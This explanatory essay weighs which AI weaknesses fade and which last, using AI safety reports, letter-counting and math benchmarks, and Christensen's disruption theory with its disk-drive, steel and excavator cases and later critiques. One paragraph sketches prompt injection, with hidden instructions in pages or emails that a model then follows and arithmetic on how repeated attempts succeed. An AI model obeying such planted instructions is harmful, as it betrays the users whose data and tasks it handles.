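# Reading Early Weaknesses in AI Systems: Which Ones Fade, Which Ones Last, and How to Tell

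## What can a weakness in today's AI say about later systems?

People use a new technology's early faults to guess how far it will go, and they have done this a great deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI faults that looked basic were gone within a year, while others remain after years of work. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

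In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, listed mathematics and science problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities used proof-checking software to certify a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found the proof by working with Claude, as Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

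The same list included writing text that is very reliably free of false statements. That weakness remains. In the month of the proof, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were giving Americans wrong information about voting.

Both entries were in the same table, and a reader in February could not have told from them which would be out of date by the end of the year. In general, a temporary weakness and a permanent one look the same when someone first finds them, because the system fails either way.

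Suppose a tester, before trying a new task on a system, gives a 60% chance that the system can do it, a 30% chance that it can't but a successor will, and a 10% chance that no system of its kind ever will. If the system fails, that rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 75% and 25%. The tester should now take a permanent limit more seriously, but a temporary weakness is still three times as likely as a permanent one, just as it was before the test. Changing that ratio takes evidence that would look different in the two cases, such as a record of how earlier versions did on the same task, or a good account of why the system fails.

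### Weakness, lasting limit, level and slope

A weakness is a task or property on which a system visibly does badly at a given date. It is a lasting limit if continued development of the same kind of system will not remove it within the period that matters.

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the last few words of that definition. A hospital choosing software for next year and a legislature writing a law meant to last twenty years can agree that a weakness will take five years to fix and still be right to treat it differently. Williams describes a "responsible" scepticism, in which people accept where AI is heading but doubt the speed and scale of the change. Such sceptics can grant that a weakness will eventually disappear and still plan around it.

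Level is how well a system performs now, and slope is how fast that performance is changing. A single test score measures the level but not the slope. For example, when FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems vetted by over 60 mathematicians, came out in 2024, the best systems scored under 2%. By the following year, OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached about 25%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

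An improving trend can mislead too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads the page or email follows them. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded falling success rates for such attacks. Seven months later, the security researcher Ariel Fogel still called the attack an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Both can be true because attackers can try many times. If each attempt works 1% of the time and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% is a real improvement, but an attacker who tries 100 times will probably still succeed. How long a weakness lasts depends on how fast the success rate falls and how low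 it must get for a given use, and security requires a very low rate.

### Three claims that people run together

"This model fails at a task", "this kind of model will always fail at it" and "no deployed product will be reliable at it" are claims that need different evidence, but people often treat them as one.

Even establishing that a current model fails at something is harder than it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that results depend heavily on the prompt and the particular examples, which makes it difficult to show with confidence that a system cannot do something. Researchers use the word elicitation for the prompting, tools, computing time and training that bring out what a model can do. When elicitation is poor, a failure may be due to how the model was tested rather than to a limit on what it can do.

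Failures by existing models can't by themselves establish that a kind of model will always fail, because that claim also covers models nobody has built yet. The claim needs a reason that applies to later models too. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, compares the sceptic's position to the remark that nobody will reach the moon by building taller towers or switching to hot air balloons. Physics explains why that remark is correct, but Carlini, a security researcher who studies language models, knows of no comparable law for them. People have instead named things that models supposedly could not do, and models have since done several of them at least in part, including learning from a handful of examples and playing better chess than the games they learned from. Carlini insists on distinguishing "can not" from "currently do not". Yet the lack of a known barrier doesn't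 show that there is none, and Carlini expects something to eventually get in the way of exponential improvement, but has no idea what.

"No deployed product will be reliable at it" is a claim about a model and the software around it, and about how many errors a particular use can tolerate. A product can do better than its model, since a model that miscounts letters can write a short program to count them and run it. A product can also do worse than the best models of its day. Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of 2024 counted letters wrong about half the time, with the Rs in "strawberry" as the standard example. Yank-Jacobs also found Google's AI Overview still suggesting in June 2026 that "Google" contains Ps.

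Letter counting also shows that a correct answer to a famous test question is not enough to declare a weakness gone. By November 2025 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they made mistakes with a misspelled "strawberry" and with made-up words. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question.

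### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. It learns grammar and arithmetic through training rather than from rules written by developers. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody decides in advance exactly which abilities will be strong, and the results are uneven enough that researchers call them "jagged". For example, a model may pass a graduate science test but miscount the objects in a picture.

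Developers then post-train this base model by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of output people prefer. Finally, they build it into a product with filters, web search and other software.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks such as FrontierMath, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures a system's level of ability, but it will be too high if the questions leaked into the training text and the model memorised the answers. It can be too low if the makers picked the questions because some model got them wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test built entirely from its own mistakes, so the absolute score on such a test means nothing. Even an accurate score of 90% on a programming benchmark doesn't mean the model can build working software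 in an office where the requirements are unclear.

### Four ways in which systems improve

Whether a weakness disappears depends on whether any available method of improving the system can fix it. There are four main methods.

Larger training means more computation, usually with a bigger network and more text. The computation used to train the most computation-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Each tenfold increase has tended to bring a predictable gain, and this pattern has held while model size grew about a millionfold. The pattern has been observed but is not guaranteed to continue, and it predicts technical measures of performance, which users may not care about. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as the pattern implied.

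Better data can mean more text, cleaner text, text in more languages, or text written by other models. Some weaknesses clearly come from the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. Collecting other text might narrow that gap, but spending more computation on the same mostly English text probably won't help much.

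Training by reward on checkable answers lets a model learn from its own attempts, whereas imitation needs human examples to copy. According to Carlini, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model by taking an existing model, giving it a lot of hard problems, and training it to do more of whatever it did when it got the answer right and less of what it did when it got the answer wrong. The method needs a trustworthy check that is easy to run. Mathematics and programming have one, since a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. Strategic planning and creative writing mostly don't, and experts disagree about how far skill gained on checkable problems carries over to other tasks.

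The fourth way is more computation or better tools at the time of use. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can spread the work over thousands of tokens by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought. Critics used to argue that the limit per token meant a model could never solve problems needing many steps. Models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to go step by step. In such cases the weakness goes away without any change to the weights. Tools such as a web browser or a way to run code can have the same effect.

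The mix of routes to improvement affects how to read a trend. Since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from size. Carlini recalls people saying in 2024 that language models had plateaued around GPT-4, shortly before models trained by reward on their own reasoning moved past it. Those people may have been right about the returns to size, but they were watching only one of the four routes.

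Bowman gives another reason to expect failures to be less durable than successes: developers deliberately carry successes from one generation of models to the next, but don't try to preserve failures. However, developers don't always manage to remove the failures they want to remove. For years they have wanted models to stop making false statements, and models still make them.

### Anchoring on a first impression

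Even when people have the right evidence, they may move too little from where they started. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then had each participant move up or down from it to an estimate. The number had no bearing on the answer, yet the median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

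A second experiment is closer to the problem of judging a technology early. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people don't have time to finish, they work out the first few steps and then adjust the result, but not nearly enough.

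If AI capability compounds, people extrapolating from its early steps could underestimate it in the same way. This is an analogy, since the students were doing sums and AI progress may not compound for long. But Carlini's experience fits the pattern. Carlini admits to treating language models as toys with no practical use from about 2018 to 2021, and to keeping that view through the release of GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, each a large advance on the last. People can also anchor too high. Someone who first saw a model in an impressive demonstration may be slow to notice how often it fails in ordinary work.

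### The cost of each error

Bowman, then at New York University, used the term "underclaiming" for describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows. Overclaiming is the reverse.

Overclaiming encourages people to deploy systems recklessly where mistakes do serious harm. It also leads to disappointment, which makes funders and the public discount the next claim even if it is true.

Bowman argues that underclaiming backfires, though it can look like the safe error and some researchers may play down a system's abilities in the hope of discouraging its use. A company that sees a system working well for its own purposes will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't work, and will then also ignore their correct warnings that it treats some groups of people unfairly. People who believe that a technology can't do much also have no reason to prepare for what happens when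 it can, and Bowman wanted that preparation to begin well before more capable systems arrived. Bowman had evidence that underclaiming was common in published research on language.

Governments can make the same two errors, and they have less time to wait for evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns policymakers against both underestimating capabilities that are emerging quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may never lead to practical uses. It calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" because rules made early may be useless or harmful, but conclusive evidence may arrive only after the risk does.

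## How does an inferior technology overtake a better one?

The best-known study of how a product's early faults mislead people is a work of business history, *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997). Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, wanted to know why well-managed companies kept losing their markets to products worse than their own. The book expands on an answer he published with Bower in 1995 and uses a database of every disk drive model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994.

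Christensen found that established disk-drive makers led every innovation that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted, including the hardest ones. IBM and its rivals, for example, each spent more than $100 million developing a new kind of read-write head. Firms like these then lost their markets to makers of small drives built largely from off-the-shelf parts. The data therefore didn't support the first explanation he tested, that technology had moved too fast for the leading firms.

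### Performance supplied and performance demanded

Christensen explains this with two lines on a chart. One shows the performance that customers can use, which rises as they find more to do with the product. The other shows the performance that makers supply. In many markets the second line is steeper, so makers end up offering more than most customers can use, which Christensen calls overshooting. A product that was once too weak for those customers can then become good enough, and they start to choose on size, price or convenience rather than performance.

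A sustaining innovation improves a product on the measure that existing customers already pay for. The improvement can be small or radical. A disruptive innovation starts out worse on that measure, serves a fringe market that values something else about it, and improves until it takes over the main market. The fringe may be the cheapest part of an existing market, or people who previously bought nothing. The same invention can be either kind, depending on how a firm uses it. For example, RCA put transistors into products for its existing vacuum-tube markets, while Sony put them into pocket radios for teenagers (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018, *Disruptive Innovation*).

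Established firms usually have good reasons to ignore the entrant. Their customers say they don't want the new product, the market for it is small, and the profit on each sale is lower. A project with a large market and known buyers will win funding over one without them, even when senior managers have asked for the riskier project. As the entrant's product improves, the entrant can make more money by selling to more demanding customers. The established firm can too, so it gives up its least profitable buyers rather than fighting for them.

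### Disk drives

In the late 1970s, mainframe computers used drives with 14-inch disks. Between 1978 and 1980, four new companies developed 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes, so they had no use for the new drives. But minicomputers, which stood beside a desk, had no room for a 14-inch drive, and their makers would pay more per megabyte for a smaller one.

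The disk capacity that minicomputer buyers used grew about 25% a year, while makers of 8-inch drives increased their drives' capacity by more than 40% a year. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives held enough for the smaller mainframes and cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch model, the rest were about two years late, and all of them eventually left the industry. The 8-inch drives they did produce performed as well as the entrants' drives, so their engineers were not the problem.

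Makers of 8-inch drives were then overtaken in the same way. In 1981, a typical 5.25-inch drive was worse than an 8-inch drive on capacity (10 megabytes vs. 60), access time (160 milliseconds vs. 30) and cost per megabyte ($200 vs. $50). But it was lighter (6 pounds vs. 21) and cheaper overall ($2,000 vs. $3,000), which suited the new desktop computers. The capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew about 50% a year through the 1980s, twice as fast as desktop users' needs.

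Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive, then made the same mistake. In early 1985 its engineers showed customers working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. The prototypes held 20 megabytes, but the customers wanted 40 or 60 for their next desktop machines. Seagate's marketers and executives argued that 3.5-inch drives could never cost less per megabyte than 5.25-inch drives, and the executives cancelled the project. Seagate finally shipped a 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, the year the capacity of such drives caught up with what desktop buyers demanded. By then the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of them. The customers had described their needs accurately, but the 1985 prototypes couldn't support the claim that no future 3.5-inch drive would cost less per megabyte.

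### Steel and excavators

In steel, the inferior technology took over more slowly. Integrated mills make steel from iron ore, while minimills melt scrap in electric arc furnaces. In the 1960s, minimills could make only low-quality steel, which they sold as rebar, the bars that reinforce concrete. Integrated mills earned a gross margin of just 7% on rebar, according to Missouri S&T's *Disruptive Innovation Theory*, and minimills could produce steel for about 20% less.

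Giving up rebar made the integrated mills look more profitable. For example, a mill that sold $100 million of rebar at a 7% margin and $100 million of other steel at 20% would have an overall margin of 13.5%. If it dropped the rebar, its margin would rise to 20%, but its gross profit would fall from $27 million to $20 million. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the mills might have defended their rebar business if they had measured profit per ton instead of profit as a percentage.

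The minimills used their earnings to improve, moved into structural beams, and by the 1990s and 2000s were making sheet steel, the integrated mills' core product. At each step the integrated mills chose "not to fight but to flee", as Christensen put it in remarks that Digital Commerce 360 reported. A new method of casting thin slabs made it possible for minimills to enter the sheet market. Nucor, the leading minimill company, had 7% of North American sheet steel within seven years of opening its first thin-slab plant, according to Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption*. The integrated mills lost much of the market but did not disappear. Microeconomic Insights' *The productivity impact of new technology* reports that the less productive integrated plants closed while more efficient ones survived.

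Established excavators moved their buckets with cables, while the newcomers' machines used hydraulic cylinders. Bucyrus-Erie, a leading maker of cable excavators, anticipated the rise of hydraulics and bought a small hydraulic crane company in 1948. Construction Equipment's *Bucyrus-Erie Hydraulic Excavators* notes that the early hydraulic machines that followed did not hurt its cable sales. In Christensen's account, the firm's mistake was building a hybrid of cable and hydraulic parts for its existing customers. They judged the hybrid on capacity and reach, where it was weak, and it never became a commercial success. Makers of hydraulic machines eventually displaced all the cable shovel makers.

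Christensen also describes similar faults in early steamships, which were slower, less reliable and more expensive to run than sailing ships. Ocean shippers couldn't use them, but these faults mattered less on rivers and lakes, where being able to move without wind was very useful. Builders improved their engines there for years before steamships took over ocean transport.

Researchers dispute how well some of these cases fit the theory. *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (Danneels, 2004) adds that every technology in Christensen's case studies went on to succeed.

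### How long does catching up take?

If both of Christensen's lines grow by a steady percentage, simple arithmetic gives the date at which they cross. Suppose that buyers in the main market need a performance of 100, that their need grows 10% a year, and that an entrant starts at 20. After *t* years the need is 100 × 1.10ᵗ, and the entrant supplies 20 × (1 + *g*)ᵗ, where *g* is its yearly growth rate. The two are equal when

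*t* = ln(100/20) ÷ ln((1 + *g*)/1.10)

At 50% annual growth, the entrant catches up in 1.609 ÷ 0.310, or about 5 years. At 15%, it takes 1.609 ÷ 0.0445, or about 36 years. At 10% or less, it never catches up.

The table gives the years needed for three starting points and three growth rates. The need still starts at 100 and grows 10% a year.

| Entrant starts at | 15% growth | 30% growth | 50% growth |
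|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.8 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 36.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 20.6 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

A technology whose performance starts at 10 and grows 50% a year reaches 1,000 more than a decade before one that starts at 40 and grows 15% a year. An early demonstration would mislead most observers, because the second technology would look four times as good.

The result is also very sensitive to the entrant's growth rate when the entrant is growing only slightly faster than the need. Starting from 20, growth of 12% means a wait of about 89 years, and growth of 20% means about 18. Someone who misjudges a slow entrant's growth by a few percentage points can therefore be wrong by decades. The calculation also assumes constant growth, but a technology's improvement often slows as it approaches a ceiling.

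A weakness can stop mattering to some users years before it stops mattering to others, so a single date for its disappearance may not mean much. In Christensen's disk-drive figures, an 8-inch drive held up to 40 megabytes in 1980, when mainframe makers wanted at least 300. If the drives' capacity grew 40% a year and the makers' needs grew 15%, the drives would catch up in about ten years, in 1990. Yet they were replacing 14-inch drives in the cheaper mainframes by the mid-1980s, because buyers of those machines needed less capacity than the typical mainframe customer.

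### The extendable core

Even a product that can be improved may not overtake its rivals, because the improvements may remove whatever made it attractive. Christensen and colleagues found that the pace of disruption varied widely. New disk-drive firms displaced old ones every few years, while this took several decades in steel and discount retailing. It hardly happened in hotels for a long time.

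A Holiday Inn is cheaper and less luxurious than a Four Seasons. To win over Four Seasons guests, it would need a prime location, better rooms and a large, expensive staff. It could pay for all of these, but then its costs would be as high as a Four Seasons' and it would have to charge similar prices.

Wessel and Christensen (2012), in *Surviving Disruption*, use this example, from their colleague Michael Raynor, to explain an extendable core. This is the part of a technology or business model that lets an entrant improve where it is weak without losing its original advantage. The budget hotel didn't have one. The 5.25-inch drive did, because engineers could pack more data onto its disks without making them bigger, and so did minimills, because their cheaper process could, with development, produce better grades of steel.

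This is how the theory explains when a weakness lasts. It suggests that it is more useful to ask what fixing the weakness would cost, and whether people would still have a reason to choose the product afterwards, than to ask how bad the product is now.

An industry without an extendable core can later gain one. Christensen and colleagues argue that Airbnb may have brought one to lodging. Airbnb started with travellers who couldn't afford a hotel and would accept a stranger's spare room. Its online matching and reviews then helped it attract more demanding guests without taking on a hotel chain's costs. Budget hotels had failed for decades to move upmarket, but an observer who concluded that no cheap lodging could do so would have been wrong. The theory is of limited help in predicting such a change because, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have only tentatively described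 the kinds of technology or business model that cause it.

### What carries over to AI

Christensen was explaining what happens to companies. *No, disruption isn't a strategy* (Hogg, 2026), written for the Christensen Institute, calls disruptive innovation "a theory of competitive response". For example, the 14-inch drive makers all failed, while disk drives as a technology did very well. Someone who has found a weakness in an AI system usually wants to know instead whether the technology will improve enough to remove it.

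Christensen's theory largely assumes that the inferior technology will improve fast enough. He measured the 40% yearly growth in 8-inch drive capacity after it had happened. The theory explains why the drives' makers wanted to reach richer customers, but not why they were able to improve the drives so quickly. If capacity had grown 10% a year, the drives would never have caught up with mainframe needs. Nobody could have worked out the true rate in 1980 from the behaviour of customers and managers, because it depended on engineering. Progress in the older kind of read-write head was levelling off by the end of the 1980s, and the industry kept up its pace because firms had spent years and large sums developing replacements.

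The distinction between performance supplied and performance needed also applies to AI, since different uses tolerate different numbers of errors. But AI systems have many more dimensions that matter to users than disk drives did, which buyers chose mainly for capacity and size. Danneels makes this objection with cars, listing more than fifteen things that buyers weigh, from range and crash safety to noise and the risk of theft. Language models are more like cars than disk drives. Their performance can exceed what users need in mathematics but fall short in factual accuracy, so a single pair of lines for performance supplied and needed can't show both.

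The extendable core is probably the most useful idea here for AI. Much of a language model's appeal is that it is cheap and quick. When a model counts letters correctly by writing a short program, it stays cheap and quick, so that fix extends the core. If a firm can make legal answers reliable only by having a lawyer check each one, it loses that advantage, as Holiday Inn would by hiring a luxury hotel's staff. Using more computation per answer falls between the two, because it raises the cost of each answer but computation keeps getting cheaper.

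In *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, a Christensen Institute view of AI, Ojomo (2025) writes that organisations first adopt tools such as ChatGPT for narrow, assistive tasks that many of them regard as experimental. Ojomo expects lower costs, new markets and competition to keep the tools improving until they move into core work and displace existing ways of doing it, but writes that the path of improvement is as hard to predict for AI as it was for transistors and minimills. Ojomo therefore predicts the direction of change but not its speed, which in the calculation above made the difference between 5 years and 36.

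Gautam Mukunda, a friend of Christensen's, is much more critical of the AI industry. In a February 2026 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, he applies the theory to different firms, casting the leading AI companies as the incumbents. They spend heavily to serve their most demanding users, while cheaper competitors offer last year's capability to everyone else. DeepSeek, for example, charged about 90% less than OpenAI for comparable access. Mukunda cites a study in which the cost per token at a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but he adds that newer models use so many more tokens that total costs have risen.

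Mukunda sees evidence of overshoot in the users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth they preferred to its successor's greater ability. This evidence is fairly weak, because by Mukunda's own figures only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o daily, and people who miss a model's warmth may still have use for more capability. The price comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on knowing why people choose a model.

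Mukunda accepts that useful intelligence may have no upper limit, but argues that the theory requires only that most customers have enough, not all. Mukunda makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, treating it as a sudden leap that would follow different economic rules. Short of that, Mukunda estimates that cheap imitators trail the leading models by months, compared with years for disk drives. If that is right, a weakness found only in cheap models probably won't last long, because the leading models are proof that it can be fixed. There is no such example to copy for a weakness that the leading models still have.

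## How often do inferior technologies overtake better ones?

The histories of disk drives and steel show that a poor product can improve until it takes over a market, but not how often this happens. To find out, some researchers have rechecked whether Christensen's own examples fit his theory, and others have followed every technology in a market, including those that failed.

### Christensen's 77 cases

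*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015, is the best-known check of Christensen's examples. Christensen had dismissed earlier statistical tests as too blunt and argued that detailed case histories supported him. King and Baatartogtokh therefore asked at least one expert about each of 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor.

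The interviewers spoke to about 80 people. King (2017) reports in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that 58% were academics, 18% had written book-length histories outside academia, 10% were financial analysts and 14% had taken part in the industries themselves. The interviewers promised anonymity and did not mention disruption until the end, so that opinions of the theory would not influence the answers.

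In the survey, interviewers asked experts on each case whether the industry had sizeable firms before the newcomer arrived, whether those firms were improving, and whether they were improving faster than most customers could absorb. They also asked whether the established firms could have made a simpler, cheaper product at a profit, whether laws or contracts stopped them from responding, and whether the leading firms "floundered", which the interviewers explained as losing significant market share. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh used the answer that favoured the theory.

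| What the theory expects | Cases that fit, out of 77 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were on a path of steady improvement | 53 | 69% |
| They were overshooting what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| They were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 | 61% |
| They floundered as a result of the newcomer | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Salesforce, QuickBooks and Amazon were among the few cases that fitted the theory well. In most of the others, the older product had not improved beyond what customers needed. Computer animation, for example, replaced hand drawing because hand drawing cost too much, not because hand-drawn films were better than audiences wanted. One doctor, asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before endoscopy arrived, asked whether that would mean "too little risk of death?" In other cases, the older businesses had not been improving. Large slaughterhouses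 near the railways, for instance, replaced local butchers who had used the same tools for decades.

King and Baatartogtokh found other explanations for the established firms' troubles. In at least 30% of the cases, a new opportunity had attracted many firms, and the newcomers outnumbered the established ones. If 95 newcomers and 5 established firms each try a different idea, and all are equally good at choosing, a newcomer will have the best idea 95% of the time. A historian might then wrongly conclude that the established firms were worse at spotting good ideas.

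### How much does the 9% figure show?

The same journal later printed responses in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objected that more than 40 earlier articles had already tested the theory, that it has more than four elements, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, also rejected the conclusions. Ezra Zuckerman of MIT suggested that the most important parts of the theory may not be the ones its supporters and critics argue about. If so, the theory could still be useful even though few cases meet all four conditions.

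The complaint about the number of experts is partly fair, since there was little more than one per case. King and Baatartogtokh reply that a few random errors would not change their main findings. They are probably right about overshooting, because dozens of experts would have to be wrong to reverse that result.

In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, published on Digitopoly, Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto raises a more damaging objection to the headline figure. Gans uses steady improvement to decide which cases count. The theory is about well-run firms, so the 24 cases without such firms don't test it and should be excluded. Gans also regards overshooting as a side issue, because a firm can give its current customers exactly what they want and still lose to a newcomer. Requiring overshooting limits the total considerably, since only the 17 cases that showed it could have met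 all four conditions.

Gans would instead count how many of the leading firms failed in the 53 remaining cases, using a stricter test of failure than floundering. The published totals don't give that number. Floundering occurred in 48 of all 77 cases, so it occurred in between 24 and 48 of the 53. That is 45% to 91%, so the theory could look either mediocre or very good.

Baatartogtokh replied under the post that overshooting can't be a side issue, because Christensen uses it to explain why newcomers have an opening. Baatartogtokh also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves, so the test should have been easy. Even so, the established firms did not flounder in 29 of the cases.

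Gans's reading is more helpful for judging a technology rather than a company. A newcomer can improve enough to replace an older product whether or not the older product was better than anyone needed. But neither reading gives the odds of that happening, because the list contains hardly any technologies that stayed bad.

### Studying only the winners

Christensen never claimed that every potentially disruptive technology succeeds, but all of his examples did, as Danneels pointed out. Danneels's counter-example is Iridium, a global satellite phone system that failed. Choosing cases by how they turned out, known as selection on the outcome, hides how often similar cases failed.

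Studying only the inferior technologies that overtook better ones doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose 100 technologies enter their markets performing worse than the leading product, and 10 eventually overtake it. A historian who studies those 10 will find that every one started out worse, and would find the same if only 1 had succeeded, or 50. To judge the chances of a product that is inferior now, we need to know what fraction of all such products succeed, which means counting the failures too.

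Danneels called on researchers to start from a complete list of technologies, perhaps all those from a field such as genetics, and see what became of them over several decades.

In a 2013 post on Digitopoly, Gans argued that most new technologies that perform worse on the important measures continue to do so. This would explain why established firms so often wait to adopt them. If nearly every inferior technology caught up, these firms would learn to adopt early. But a firm that builds a weak component into its products will annoy its customers, probably for nothing. A new firm risks less by trying the component because it has no customers yet.

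Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu tested part of this argument on almost six decades of the speech recognition industry. Firms with disruptive technologies tended to compete with established firms at first and cooperate with them later, once the market had shown that the technology worked. An established firm's lack of interest in a new technology is therefore poor evidence that the technology has no future, since the firm may be waiting for someone else to test it. However, Gans offers no count to support the claim about most technologies.

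### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, came much closer to what Danneels had asked for. They studied the markets for electrical lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. In each of the seven, they looked for every technology ever sold, successful or not. They counted all products that rely on the same scientific principle as one technology, so all fluorescent lamps are one technology and all LEDs another. This gave them 36 technologies, which they followed for an average of 50 years.

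Sood and Tellis then picked the main measure of performance in each market, such as storage capacity for computer memory. A technology "attacks from below" if, when it first goes on sale, it is worse on that measure than the best existing technology. They looked separately at whether the new technology later outperformed the old one and whether it displaced the leading firm. They counted a displacement when a firm selling the new technology gained a larger market share than the biggest firm selling the old one.

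Of the 36 technologies, 17 (47%) attacked from below, meaning they started out worse. About 6 of those 17 later took the lead in performance, and about 5 displaced the leading firm (16% and 14% of the whole sample). So roughly one inferior technology in three eventually overtook the better one.

Sood and Tellis conclude that "disruptive technologies" rarely disrupt, and several of their other results also contradict Christensen. Established firms introduced just over half of the technologies that initially performed worse than the leading one, though Christensen had said newcomers led every time. Only 12% of those technologies were cheaper than the leading one when they went on sale. Newcomers with such technologies, the classic story of disruption, accounted for a quarter of the cases in which a leading firm lost its place.

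One of their results deserves less weight. In their statistical model, technologies that attacked from below were significantly less likely to displace the leading firm. But their percentages imply only 8 displacements in all, about 5 of them by technologies that attacked from below. The raw counts therefore point in the opposite direction, and the result depends on how the model adjusts for price, firm size and several other factors, with very few events to base those adjustments on.

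One in three is also a rough figure. It leaves out technologies that never reached the market, so the rate for everything that looks poor in a laboratory is presumably lower. But some technologies needed more time than the study covered. RCA introduced LED lighting in 1971, when it was worse than existing lamps, and it still hadn't overtaken them when the lighting data ended in 2000. LEDs have since become the standard household lamp. Sood and Tellis acknowledge that the cut-off could affect their results, but they note that disruption was far from universal even among technologies that had 40 years or more to overtake their rivals.

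The study also found that a newcomer was more likely to pass the leader if its performance had risen more over the previous year or if it had launched at a lower price. The first result is partly arithmetic, because a technology that is improving quickly tends to catch up sooner. Even so, a newcomer's rate of improvement gave information about its chances of overtaking that its starting performance did not.

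Even the rate of improvement can mislead over short periods. Most of the technologies improved in bursts separated by long periods without progress. Gas-discharge lighting did not improve for many years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, then improved sharply after almost two decades and regained the lead. Someone who had judged it during the pause would have wrongly concluded that it had reached its limit.

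### Disputes over the disk-drive record

Researchers have also questioned the evidence from the disk-drive industry, on which Christensen based his theory. *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory* (Konno, 2026) reports his count of 116 new technologies that disk-drive makers developed between the 1950s and the 1990s. Even in this industry, only 5 of the 116, or about 4%, were disruptive, and the other 111 were sustaining. Christensen found that no established leader kept a top position after any of the 5 disruptive technologies.

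McKendrick, Doner and Haggard disputed those 5 in 2000. According to Danneels, they found that only the move to 5.25-inch drives clearly fitted the pattern in which newcomers win and established firms fail. In the move to 3.5-inch drives, a group of established firms survived even though they were often late. King and Christopher Tucci found that firms with more experience of earlier drives were more likely to enter new markets and less likely to leave the industry. Henry Chesbrough found much the same, and also that established firms lost their lead in the United States but kept it in Japan.

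These studies don't refute Christensen outright. Danneels notes that King and Tucci, and also Chesbrough, measured entry and survival, whereas Christensen's claim was about losing market leadership. A firm can lose the lead and still survive for decades. The Japanese result is harder to reconcile with his theory. If the same change in technology ruined the leaders in one country but not in another, then national conditions such as venture capital and the ease of hiring away engineers must also have mattered.

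The historian Jill Lepore brought the argument to a wide audience in the *New Yorker* in 2014. She objected that Christensen had counted a disk-drive firm as a success if its revenue reached $50 million in any one year, even if it collapsed afterwards. She pointed out that the divisions leading the industry in 2014 had also led it in the 1980s, and that US Steel, supposedly a victim of the minimills, was still the country's largest steelmaker. She also cited the Disruptive Growth Fund, which opened in 2000, did badly and closed in 2002.

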